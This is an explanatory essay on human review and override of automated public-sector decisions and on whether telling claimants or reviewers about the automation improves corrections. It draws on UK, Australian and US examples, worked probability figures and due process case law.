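# Human override of automated decisions when nobody is told that automation was involved

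## Who can correct an automated decision, and who is told about the machine

Public bodies and companies use software to decide who gets a benefit, a loan, a job interview or a place in a care programme. A decision about a person is automated when software wholly or largely determines the outcome. The software can be simple. Australia's aged-care system sorts older people into funding levels with what the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) describes as a rules-based algorithm, a fixed set of instructions that an official could work through on paper. Other systems use a learned model, a statistical formula that a computer has fitted to past cases.

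Both kinds go wrong, and the usual safeguard is a person who can correct the mistake. That person may approve the machine's output before the decision takes effect (sign-off), or examine the case again afterwards because the affected person has objected (review on request). Review on request may happen inside the organisation or before a tribunal or court. A human overrides the machine's outcome by replacing it with a different one, and anyone with the power to do so, from a caseworker to a judge, is a reviewer.

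All of this assumes that someone has a reason to check the machine's work closely. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), notes that people do not always know when they face an automated decision. Sometimes the reviewer does not know either. In such cases, whether human correction still works may depend on the stage the decision has reached.

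### One claim, from application to tribunal

Suppose Ruth, who cleans offices and has just lost half her hours, applies online for a benefit that tops up low wages. She enters her rent, savings and earnings. Within seconds, software compares her entries with past claims and estimates an 81 in 100 chance that hers contains fraud or error. Her recent change of address raised the estimate. The department has set a threshold of 70 in 100. Claims below it go straight through, but the system flags Ruth's and holds back payment before anyone has read it.

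The flag sends Ruth's file to a caseworker, whose screen shows the score, the words "high risk" and a suggestion to refuse. The caseworker finds that Ruth's payslips do not match the hours she declared, and signs the refusal. This is the first point at which a human could override the suggestion. A phone call would have shown that Ruth's employer pays a month in arrears, so the payslips still show her old hours.

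The department then sends Ruth a letter with the outcome, a short reason ("we could not verify your earnings") and a deadline for asking for another look. The letter doesn't mention the score. Nobody can override the decision at this stage, but later chances to do so depend on the letter, because they arise only if Ruth objects.

Ruth objects, writing that her figures are right. A second official in the same department could override the refusal, but finds the same mismatch in the file and upholds the decision. Ruth appeals to a tribunal, where a judge from outside the department can also replace the decision. One question about her pay date would settle the matter. How much the judge knows about the score depends on which papers the department files. The judge may see only that two officials seem to have reached the same view independently.

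In Britain, people who have just applied for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance on their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) provided 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. According to its public record of the tool, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a machine-learning model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent and refers the riskiest ones to an employee, who approves or declines them. The department says the process involves no automated decision-making, which is true of the requests that the model refers. But the same record compares their payment times with those of requests "approved automatically", so a request that no control picks out may never reach a person. Claimants can appeal by the ordinary route, and the department has no separate process for cases that the model picked.

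The Guardian's 2023 diagram *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* shows that the department pauses payment while a human checks a flagged claim, and then feeds the result back into the algorithm. If the caseworker wrongly refuses the claim as fraudulent, the department may train the next version on a fraud that never happened.

It is not obvious which of these steps is "the decision". Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, argue that a decision is hard to locate in a process with several stages, and that automation early on can rule out outcomes even though a person acts later. Ruth's rent falls due while her payment is on hold. A judge can restore the money months later, but by then she may have lost the flat.

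### Four parts a machine can play

Ruth's software scored her claim and suggested an answer. It could have issued the refusal by itself. In Australia's aged-care system, algorithms in the Integrated Assessment Tool set an older person's funding class and, for support at home, a priority category. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that an assessor takes part but has no legal authority to change the result, even on judging it clinically inappropriate. A person's involvement is therefore little evidence that anyone can override the decision. The Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of federal agencies, recommended a law that would let officials substitute their own decision. The department did not commit to this and pointed to an existing, more limited way of escalating complex cases. The investigation did not establish how often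 people received an incorrect outcome, so it is unknown how much harm the lack of an override does.

Other systems make a recommendation and leave the last step to an official. In 2017, police in Durham, in the north of England, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers still chose between custody and rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they often followed the tool. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which a human signs off but the machine in effect decides. Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence of this, since officers would also often agree with a tool that was usually right. The difference between deciding and recommending still matters legally. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that British law requires certain safeguards, including the provision of information, only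 for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

A machine may also only select which files a person reviews. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), DWP is testing a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review, and says that staff will make all the decisions. The legal magazine Counsel describes a scoring tool that already covers every recipient of housing benefit. The people selected face delay and scrutiny that others do not, and no reviewer sees the errors in the files that the machine passes over.

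Officials can also easily describe selection so narrowly that they leave out the model's role. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation since 2023, and what proportion the department had upheld. The minister gave no such figures in her written answer, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). She replied that the department does not use these models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That is consistent with its use of the advances model, which sends requests to an employee who checks them before payment and decides what follows, but few readers would guess from the answer that the model exists.

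Nevada has introduced software at the appeal stage. When someone contests a decision on unemployment benefits, a state employee acting as referee holds a hearing. A Google-run tool then reviews the evidence and the law and writes a ruling for the referee to sign, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. Officials said that the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours for a person, and that human checking adds ten to thirty minutes. The contract requires that nine in ten of the tool's rulings be correct, as judged by state workers. If the tool only just met that standard, referees would have to catch one wrong draft in every ten. In testing, the tool sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law, a fault the agency says it has fixed.

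The state does not ask claimants for consent, and Senator Dina Neal objects that it is contracting away their rights without their knowledge. Claimants also cannot opt out, according to *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent. Someone in Ruth's position who appeals to get a human judgement could receive text written by a machine and signed by a human.

### What a notice contains, and who receives it

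Notice of automation means telling somebody that a machine was involved. The department could have told Ruth only that. It could also have told her what the software did in her case: that it scored her claim as high risk, that her change of address counted against her, and that the caseworker saw the score. Separately, it could have told her that a person would look at her claim again if she asked.

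Her letter offers only a review of the decision. She can object, and she will argue about her earnings, the point that matters in her case, but she cannot argue that the score relied on something irrelevant. She also has no reason to suspect that other cleaners paid in arrears have received the same refusal, so a fault in the system looks to her like one official's mistake.

DWP's practice with advances is similar. Claimants can appeal, but DWP's fairness assessment of the model, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), cites the department's Personal Information Charter as the notice of software. The charter is a general privacy policy that mentions artificial intelligence as one way the department may process data. Every claimant gets the same text, so none can learn from it whether the model picked out their request. Aged care in Australia is closer to the reverse. The tool is public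 knowledge, and the department published information about the classification algorithm in October 2026. But the Ombudsman found that public information did not adequately explain how answers turn into results, and the government does not expect a review route for exceptional circumstances to open until January 2027, EconoTimes reports.

Telling the reviewer about the machine is separate from telling Ruth, and it has its own effects. DWP deliberately withholds this information from its staff. The employee who checks a request for an advance does not see a risk rating or learn that the model referred the case. The department also mixes in a control group, so staff cannot infer from a referral alone that the model flagged the case. Its stated aim is to reduce human bias. This is blind review, in which the reviewer is deliberately not shown the machine's output or not told which cases it flagged.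 Under blind review, Ruth's caseworker would have seen her payslips without the words "high risk" beside them.

DWP found that the model was more likely to refer requests from some age groups than from people aged 35 to 44, although those referrals were less likely to be correct. An employee who does not know that a model made the referral cannot allow for that weakness. Huq argues that when AI materially influences an authority's decisions, the authority should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. An authority could do that centrally without telling its caseworkers that a model was involved. Internal reviewers and judges, however, start from an existing refusal, and unless they know that a score came before it, they may take it for one person's unprompted judgement.

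### Automation bias, and wrong decisions that stand

Blind review is meant to guard against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it misses, despite evidence that it is wrong. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested classifications from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced readers, although they all had the images they needed to catch the error.

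The safeguard fails when a wrong decision stands. It has not failed if a caseworker corrects a bad score, or if a hidden score contributes to a correct refusal, although people may have other reasons to object to the secrecy. Failures are hard to count because a wrong decision that nobody contests leaves much the same record as a right one.

Accounts of such failures tend to merge three problems with different causes. One is that no human reviewed the decision. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework suspends, reduces or cancels income support when job seekers persistently miss required activities. A 2022 law required a human decision-maker to consider the person's circumstances first, but the system kept cancelling payments automatically from April 2022 to July 2024, affecting 964 people according to the news agency AAP. The cancellations were unlawful, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's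 *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025). The responsible department, DEWR, has since committed to removing automated steps where the law requires it, in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*.

In other cases a human reviewed the decision and deferred to the machine. Automation bias is one cause, but there are more ordinary ones. Between 2014 and 2019 Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, and advisers had the authority to override it. The EDPS reports that advisers had heavy workloads and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Telling those advisers more about the algorithm would not have lifted the managers' ban. Drawing on Sterz and colleagues (2024), the EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight: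 a means of intervening, relevant information, real freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. Notice that automation was involved provides only part of the relevant information and does not meet the other three conditions.

Sometimes nobody knew there was a machine output to question. If Ruth's caseworker had not known about the software, Ruth and everyone who reviewed her case after the first refusal could have argued about payslips in good faith while the software kept picking out people who had recently moved. Telling people about the software is the direct remedy, but it can make deference worse, because a reviewer who learns of the score may start to rely on it.

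Ruth would receive the same letter in all three situations. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the department's internal records showing whether anyone opened the file, for how long, and what was on the screen.

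## The argument that human review depends on notice, worked in numbers

A short formula shows how much sign-off and review on request can each correct. Let *s* be the share of wrong decisions that people catch at sign-off, *c* the share of the remaining errors that the affected people contest, and *r* the share of those contested errors that a reviewer reverses. The share of wrong decisions that somebody corrects is then

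*s* + (1 − *s*) × *c* × *r*

Arguments for notice of automation mostly concern *c* and *r*. A claimant who learns that software scored her claim has another reason to object. A reviewer who learns this can ask what the score was based on and whether the official who signed the decision did more than read the score.

Sign-off, by contrast, happens whether or not anyone objects. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, find the same division in EU data protection law, between a human "in the loop" before the decision and a human "on request" afterwards. They note in a footnote that the human in the loop is invisible to the affected person, who has no right to information about them. Ruth therefore cannot tell whether her department's *s* is 10% or 50%.

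### A thousand wrong refusals

In an invented example, software wrongly proposes to refuse 1,000 people. Caseworkers catch 100 of these errors, and the department refuses the other 900 people without telling them that software was involved. Of those, 90 object, and reviewers reverse the refusal for 45. In total, the department has corrected 145 of its 1,000 errors.

Now suppose that the department tells both the affected people and the reviewers about the software, that 30% of the 900 then object, and that reviewers reverse 80% of those refusals. Review on request corrects 216 errors, and the total rises to 316. If the department instead stays silent but improves sign-off so that caseworkers catch half of the errors, the total is 525.

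| Invented scenario | *s* | *c* | *r* | Corrected | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 10% | 10% | 50% | 145 | 855 |
| Notice | 10% | 30% | 80% | 316 | 684 |
| Better sign-off, no notice | 50% | 10% | 50% | 525 | 475 |
| Better sign-off and notice | 50% | 30% | 80% | 620 | 380 |

On these figures, notice more than doubles the number of corrections, mostly because more people object. If only *c* rose, the department would correct 235 errors, and if only *r* rose, it would correct 172. Raising both adds more corrections than the two separate gains combined, because better reviewers correct more errors when more people object.

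Better sign-off still does more than review on request, because it applies to every wrong decision, while review reaches only the people who object. Even a reviewer who never made a mistake could only bring the no-notice total to 190. Sign-off also happens early enough to save Ruth's flat.

The comparison depends on how much improvement one assumes, and going from 10% to 50% is a lot to ask of a busy office. The break-even point may be more useful. Without notice, caseworkers would have to catch 28% of errors for the department to match the 316 reached with notice. The formula can't show whether it is easier to get caseworkers from 10% to 28% or to get three times as many people to object, so that question needs evidence.

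The formula also leaves out correct decisions. Suppose that the software also proposed 9,000 correct refusals, and that notice triples objections to those as well, from 10% to 30%. Suppose too that reviewers wrongly reverse 5% of the correct refusals that people contest. With notice, reviewers then correct 171 more errors but also reverse 90 more correct refusals. Their caseload rises from 990 to 2,970. Without more reviewers, each case gets about a third of the time, and *r* may not stay at 80% for long.

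### One flag, counted twice

Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the argument for telling the reviewer more precise. Suppose that 10% of claims are fraudulent, and that the software is four times as likely to flag a fraudulent claim as an honest one, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio of four. Among 1,000 claims, 100 are fraudulent and 900 are honest. If the software flags 40 of the fraudulent claims and 90 of the honest ones, then 40 of the 130 flagged claims, or 31%, are fraudulent.

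A caseworker sees the words "high risk" on all 130 claims and writes "suspected fraud" on every one without finding anything new. This adds no information, so the chance of fraud is still 31%. But the reviewer sees a concern from "routine checks" and an official's suspicion in the file, and takes them for separate pieces of evidence of equal strength. An independent caseworker as reliable as those checks would have suspected only 16 of the 40 fraudulent claims and 9 of the 90 honest ones, so the reviewer concludes that the chance of fraud is 16 in 25, or 64%.

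The correct odds of fraud are 1:9 multiplied by 4, or 4:9. The reviewer has multiplied by 4 twice and reached 16:9. If reviewers uphold a refusal when fraud is more likely than not, the claimant loses a case that she should win. The error grows with each further official who repeats the flag. A judge who counts the flag, the caseworker and an internal reviewer as three separate opinions reaches an 88% probability of fraud.

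Hiding the software's role doesn't always cause this mistake. A judge who sees only the caseworker's suspicion, and gives it a likelihood ratio of 4, arrives at 31% without ever hearing of the software. The error occurs only when two entries come from one source, or when a reviewer gives a human opinion more weight than the score behind it deserves. For example, a judge who assumes that an experienced official studied the payslips might assign a ratio of 10 and reach 53%. A useful notice would therefore state that the caseworker saw the score and had no other evidence. A reviewer who learns only that "software helped to process this claim" can't tell that the two entries come from the same source.

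Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models it using a person who receives advice from an AI that draws on some of the same evidence. The overlap is the fraction of the AI's information that the person already has. A person who reasons correctly gives the advice less weight as the overlap grows, and none when it is complete, while a person who neglects the overlap gives the advice the same weight regardless.

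There is some evidence on how people behave in practice, and it doesn't fit the double-counting explanation especially well. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses data from ChatBench, in which 643 workers answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two AI models, both now old. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but the workers gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The data are much less informative about whether workers neglected the overlap between the AI's information and their own, because there was little overlap.

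A reviewer who discounted the caseworker's opinion that heavily would reach about 40% in the example, much closer to the truth than 64%. But the workers were discounting an AI's opinion. A reviewer who believes a colleague formed the opinion has no reason to discount it as much, so concealment may remove caution that people would otherwise have.

### Why one file cannot show a repeated error

Suppose the same software mishandles everyone whose employer pays in arrears, and the department wrongly refuses 2,000 of them. If one in ten objects, 200 files go to review, or two for each of 100 reviewers. Every reviewer sees payslips that don't match the declared hours, which could also result from an ordinary mistake by a claimant or a clerk. A reviewer who gets both cases right corrects two wrongful refusals and has no reason to suspect that the other 1,998 exist.

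Notice gives the reviewer a reason to ask whether the software is at fault, but finding out requires data from many cases, and fixing the fault requires the power to act on more than one case. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which EU institutions can use to assess themselves, covers both needs with a record and analysis of every override, regular audits of a sample of decisions (it gives 10% as an example), and authority for operators to halt the whole system when they suspect a systemic fault. The checklist also includes accessible appeals, but it has no item on telling affected people that a machine was involved.

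A 10% sample would pick up about 200 of the 2,000 refusals, as many as objections did, but one team would see them together. It would also include people who never objected. The EDPS warned in its 2025 paper that sampling comes after the harm, and that errors outside the sample may go unnoticed. The risk of missing errors matters a great deal when an error is rare, but less when it repeats thousands of times, provided that the auditors sort the cases by cause.

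### Reviewers who may not need to know

A reviewer who decides the case afresh on a full file gives the earlier opinions no weight, and so cannot count any of them twice. A judge who asks Ruth about her pay date will restore the money whether the refusal began with a model or a tired official. If this is right, *r* in the formula can be 80% without notice. The department then corrects 172 errors without notice and 316 with it, so most of the gain from notice remains, because it came from the extra people who objected.

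That gain too would disappear only if people objected just as often without being told about the software. They might, as Ruth did, and a letter with a clear reason and an easy way to appeal could raise *c* without mentioning software.

The argument also depends heavily on the reviewer having the "full file". A flag affects which documents a caseworker asks for, so the file may contain mostly documents requested because of the suspicion. Some decisions also require a judgement that checking a pay date can't settle, such as how much care a person needs. Reviewers find it harder to start afresh on these decisions, since the previous answer is the obvious place to begin.

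The EDPS describes two ways of having a second person check a decision. In a sequential check, the second person confirms or challenges what the first one decided. In a parallel check, both assess the case without knowing the other's view. The reviewer in the fraud example thought there was an independent opinion. Only a parallel check produces one, and Ruth's department used sequential checks.

A stronger objection to notice is that knowing the machine's output can make judgement worse. Amin and colleagues prove that when people neglect the overlap between the machine's evidence and their own, showing them an informative signal can make their decisions worse than if they had decided alone. Kong and colleagues find that a more capable AI can then do more damage, because it supplies more evidence to count twice. In their model, this can happen once the overlap passes a threshold, which is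 one half for a person who trusts the AI fully.

Experiments also support this. The EDPS describes a 2021 study in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imagined patients. The clinicians chose less accurately when the software's recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily readable explanation.

This could do the most harm where sign-off already works well. Suppose the department with better sign-off (525 corrections) also tells its caseworkers about the software, and they start to rely on it. If their catch rate falls from 50% to below 37.5%, notice does more harm than good, even with the extra objections and reversals. In the department whose caseworkers catch only 10%, notice still does more good than harm even if they stop catching anything.

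These findings are about people who see the output. A judge can be told that a caseworker relied on a risk score without being shown the score. Reviewers can also record their own view before learning that a machine was involved, and the EDPS suggests that auditors compare this arrangement with immediate disclosure. In DWP's blind review of advances, reviewers record their view first but aren't told about the machine afterwards.

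### Whether people can do the job at all

The formula treats *s* and *r* as numbers a department can raise. Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that a department can. He collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that nearly all of them rest on the untested assumption that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong.

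Most of the research Green reviews suggests that people can't reliably tell good automated advice from bad, and that training reduces the problem without removing it. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do depart from risk scores, but often to detain people the tool would have released. Green also reports that showing people how a model works made them worse at noticing and correcting its errors, which weakens the case for notifying reviewers.

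His objection to review on request applies to both *c* and *r*. The right to human review puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, and many lack the means or knowledge to use it. Those who use it reach a reviewer who is bad at judging algorithms. Suppose notice triples objections but reviewers reverse only 20% of the errors they see. The department then corrects 154 errors, nine more than it did without notice.

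Green also argues that human oversight makes bad systems seem respectable. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics complained, it called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" that a human would review. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then submit the justification for public approval.

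Preventing wrong refusals could matter more than anything done later. In the invented figures, if the department halved its wrong refusals to 500 and changed nothing else, about 428 people would be left with a wrong decision, compared with 684 under notice and 475 under better sign-off.

His evidence is more mixed than his conclusion suggests. He acknowledges that staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. Much of the rest concerns predictions that nobody can check when the decision is made, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, whereas Ruth's pay date can be checked with a phone call.

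*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a newer restatement of the critique, has the same difficulty. It cites a review of over a hundred studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. That is a demanding comparison, and the combination brought gains when the AI was the weaker party. A flawed system that wrongly refuses people may well be the weaker party.

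Green lists the lack of notice among the problems with government algorithms, citing the legal scholar Danielle Citron, who made the classic case for "technological due process". But he argues that even when people have notice, the human review they can then seek may not work.

The 2025 EDPS paper, a technical brief and not the supervisor's policy position, breaks this doubt into twelve flawed assumptions. Two are that the technology will meet only the conditions its designers expected and that it will pass difficult cases to a person. Seven are about how people and machines work together, including that automation leaves human judgement unchanged and that operators have the authority to override. The other three are that operators know what to do, can do it, and have the right intentions.

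Most of the twelve would stand even with full disclosure. In 2020 the English exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group knew all about the algorithm but had no power to change it.

One of the twelve is directly about transparency. According to the EDPS, explanations mostly clarify routine cases and may not expose the unusual ones where the system fails, so they can give operators false confidence. The EDPS also says organisations must explain a decision to the affected person clearly enough for her to challenge it. These positions are compatible because an explanation can encourage a claimant to object and still make a caseworker too trusting.

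### Who takes the blame

Notice may also affect whom people hold responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system's failure can take the blame for it despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that folds up to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps they should have left running, partly because the control room had no direct reading of a critical water level. Newspapers blamed human error. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring it. American coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus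 knew of the icing problem and had begun to replace the part.

The caseworker who signed Ruth's refusal is in a similar position. If nobody mentions the score, an investigator will find one official who misread some payslips. Notice does little more than make it possible to blame the system. The public knew about the automation in both of Elish's accidents, and the operators took the blame anyway. Green describes the same thing in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief knew about the match and said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed".

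Elish studied public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. She doesn't expect a crumple zone in every system. For example, when a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By then, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

She also suggests that users of new technology who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. The same point applies to claimants. A claimant who reads "we could not verify your earnings" may decide that they filled in the form badly, and never object.

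### What each side expects the evidence to show

If notice matters as much as its defenders think, experiments should find that reviewers correct more errors when they know which opinions came from a machine, without also reversing more correct decisions. People who learn that software was involved should contest decisions more often, especially wrong ones. Operating records should show more successful challenges after an organisation starts to disclose its use of automation. In past large failures, the same error should have persisted for years while people argued over single cases, and corrections should have come quickly once somebody identified the system.

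People who think notice does little expect reviewers to do equally well without it, or better when they don't see the automated output. They think objections depend on the money at stake, the effort of appealing and the reasons in the letter, so a sentence about software should hardly change them. They also expect appeals to succeed mainly because someone brings new evidence to a reviewer who looks at the whole case. Both sides expect a high success rate on appeal wherever review is thorough, so that rate can't show which side is right. Comparing similar cases with and without notice would help.

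If Green's critique is right, the forecast for both is bleaker. Reviewers would do badly with or without notice, sign-off would catch few errors even when caseworkers knew exactly what the machine did, and the large failures would end when an agency withdrew or repaired the system.

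## American courts and statutes on undisclosed automation

Long before agencies made decisions by software, American courts held that a person must be able to answer the case against them. The Constitution forbids the government to take life, liberty or property without "due process of law", and courts treat a benefit to which someone is legally entitled as property. The Supreme Court worked out what this process involves in three cases, about a trust fund, welfare payments and disability benefits. Judges now apply the test from these cases when a formula made the decision.

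### The due process test

In *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank* (1950), a bank that managed a pooled trust fund asked a court to approve its accounts and notified the fund's beneficiaries through a newspaper advertisement. The Supreme Court held that this notice was not enough for beneficiaries whose addresses the bank knew. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, recommendations from a workshop on government AI, quotes the Court's standard, which requires "notice reasonably calculated, under all the circumstances, to apprise interested parties" of the case and let them object.

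Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) explains that adequate notice covers the issues to be decided, the evidence for the government's position and how the agency decides. Courts have applied this standard to computer-printed letters. In *Cosby v. Ward* (1988), a federal appeals court found such letters deficient because they did not tell unemployment claimants that they had broken an unwritten rule of thumb. The fault was the undisclosed rule, and letters typed by a person could have had the same fault. The case therefore strongly supports disclosing what a formula did, but gives weaker support for disclosing only that a computer was involved.

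New York stopped people's welfare payments and offered a full hearing afterwards. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing first, because someone with no other income may be unable to live while waiting, let alone prepare a case. At that hearing, recipients can present evidence and cross-examine witnesses before an impartial decision-maker.

Software weakens both of those protections. A lawyer can't cross-examine a formula as they could a caseworker who doubted some payslips. Courts also define impartiality narrowly. As Citron points out, they generally disqualify a hearing officer for a personal or financial connection to the case, so an officer can believe the computer every time and still be legally impartial.

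Ruth would have a harder case to make than the *Goldberg* recipients, because she was applying for a benefit and they were losing one. Some courts have extended the protection to applicants. A federal appeals court did so in *Hamby v. Neel* (2004) for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

The third case, *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), limited *Goldberg*. George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed his medical file, and argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Court disagreed after weighing three factors: how much the person stands to lose; the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure and how much an extra procedure would reduce it; and the government's interests, including cost.

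The Court also considered how often appeals succeeded. The reversal rate was 58.6% among decisions that people took to a certain stage of appeal and 3.3% among all decisions. Neither figure is an error rate, because nobody knew how many of the uncontested decisions were wrong.

### Weighing a hidden formula

Suppose a state pays for 40 hours a week of home care for a man who can't dress himself. Software he has never heard of cuts his care to 28 hours, and the letter he gets says only that his hours have changed "based on your assessment".

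He is in a strong position on the first factor because he will feel the loss the first morning that nobody comes. That puts him closer to the welfare recipients in *Goldberg* than to Eldridge.

Concealment matters most for the second factor. The man will argue about what he knows, so he brings a doctor's letter showing that he can't dress himself. But suppose the assessment recorded this correctly and the software wrongly ignores one of his diagnoses. The hearing officer compares the letter with the file, finds that they agree and upholds the cut. For errors of this kind, *r* is close to zero however fair the officer is. The Court accepted paper procedures in *Mathews* partly because the agency told recipients its provisional view, summarised its evidence and let them see the file, and much of that justification is lost when the agency hides the formula in its letter to the recipient.

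The third factor depends on which extra procedure the man wants. Adding a paragraph about the software to every letter costs very little. Continuing his care until a hearing would mean providing 12 hours a week. Hiring an expert to analyze the formula would be expensive, and Citron argues that the usual way of weighing costs is flawed here.

Suppose the expert costs $60,000, the lost care is worth $9,000 a year, and there is a 30% chance of finding an error that would restore it. The expected yearly gain for this man alone is $2,700, so a court would probably refuse. But if the same error would have affected 500 people, the expected gain is $1.35 million. The expert is worth the money once 23 people share the problem. Once someone corrects a program, the correction costs almost nothing to use again. Citron contrasts this with school suspensions, where a fuller hearing for one pupil means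 paying for a fuller hearing for every later pupil.

Her argument works only for shared errors. If the 500 people lost their hours because 500 assessors each made a different typing error, an expert on the formula would help none of them. The state can also fairly count the cost of the extra appeals that notice prompts, including appeals against correct decisions. That cost is a better reason to limit hearings than to leave the formula out of the letter.

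### What four courts found

Idaho pays for the care of adults with developmental disabilities and gives each of them a yearly budget. In 2011 many of these budgets fell. The people affected learned the new figure but could not see how a formula had produced it, and when their lawyers asked, the state's health department called the formula a trade secret. If someone appealed, the hearing officer could check the answers on the assessment form but not the calculation.

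In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a class of about 4,000 people sued over the Idaho Medicaid agency's budget tool. The lawsuit forced the agency to disclose the tool's formula, which it had built on past records after discarding most of them as incomplete or unreliable. In 2016 a federal judge held that the tool was arbitrary and violated due process. The ruling came four years after the case began, so identifying the system didn't bring a quick correction. Lawfare reports that a woman with severe physical disabilities described at its workshop how difficult it was to challenge the agency after it adopted an automated process for assessing need.

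Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to decide how many hours of home care a disabled or elderly person received. The state then began using software that sorted people into groups by their answers to a long questionnaire, and the group determined the hours. Some people lost a large part of their care although their condition had not improved. The nurses who visited them could see this but could no longer adjust the hours. People could use an appeal to check whether the nurse had recorded their answers correctly, but it was a poor way to challenge the number of hours, which followed from the group.

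In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court ruled for the recipients because the department's required public notice of the proposed rule did not make clear that a formula would replace the nurses' discretion. The ruling did not depend on the letters sent to individuals. The litigation also revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy wrongly. The nurses and recipients had the best chance of noticing this error, but they saw only the questions and a total. Among these cases, this is the clearest example of an error that individual appeals would not have found.

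The teachers in the Houston case knew that software was used to rate them. The school district licensed a system from the company SAS that estimated how much each teacher had added to pupils' test scores, and it used the ratings in deciding whom to dismiss. The teachers knew their scores, but SAS kept the calculations confidential, the district did not check them, and the teachers' own expert couldn't reproduce them. An error in one teacher's data could also go uncorrected, because the scores depended on each other and changing one meant rerunning the analysis for everyone.

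In 2017 a federal judge let the due process claim proceed, reasoning that teachers who can't verify a score have no real way to contest being fired because of it. The judge did not order SAS to publish its method, but said the district would have to stop using the scores to fire teachers if it could not provide due process while protecting the company's secrets. The district settled later that year, before a final judgment.

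In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the reviewer was the sentencing judge. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin, and his pre-sentence report included a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the score when sentencing him to prison. Loomis and the judge could both see the score and Loomis's answers to the tool's questions, but its developer would not disclose how it weighted the answers to calculate the score.

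The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence because he could check his answers and the judge had other reasons for imposing it. *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), by the Chicago law professor Aziz Huq, quotes the court's rule that a risk score "may not be considered as the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community. Reports with such a score must also warn the judge in writing that the method is secret, that the tool compares offenders with a national sample that nobody had validated for Wisconsin, and that studies have raised questions about whether it overstates the risk posed by minority offenders.

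This warning gives the judge unusually explicit notice, but it is hard to act on. A judge who reads that scores may be too high for some defendants doesn't learn whether this defendant's score is too high, or by how much. The judge could disregard the score, follow it or guess at a correction, and all three would be equally consistent with the warning. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's own lack of understanding of the tool had been a problem.

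None of the four cases involved complete concealment. The people in Houston and Wisconsin knew about the software, and those in Idaho and Arkansas knew at least that something other than a person's judgement had set the figure. None of them had a way to check the results, which supports a fuller notice over a bare one. In Idaho and Arkansas, access to the method exposed errors that years of individual appeals could have missed.

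Court cases are poor evidence of how often this happens, because judgments record only the disputes that reached court. To get there, someone had to suspect the system, find a lawyer and pursue the case for years. Lawyers also look for claims that many people share, as they did in Idaho, so rare errors are less likely to appear. Even the Michigan unemployment litigation, over fraud accusations that no human had checked, began with people who knew that the state had accused them. If a caseworker quietly follows a score and the decision letter gives an ordinary reason, there may be nothing to sue over, so a search of case law would find few such decisions even if they were common.

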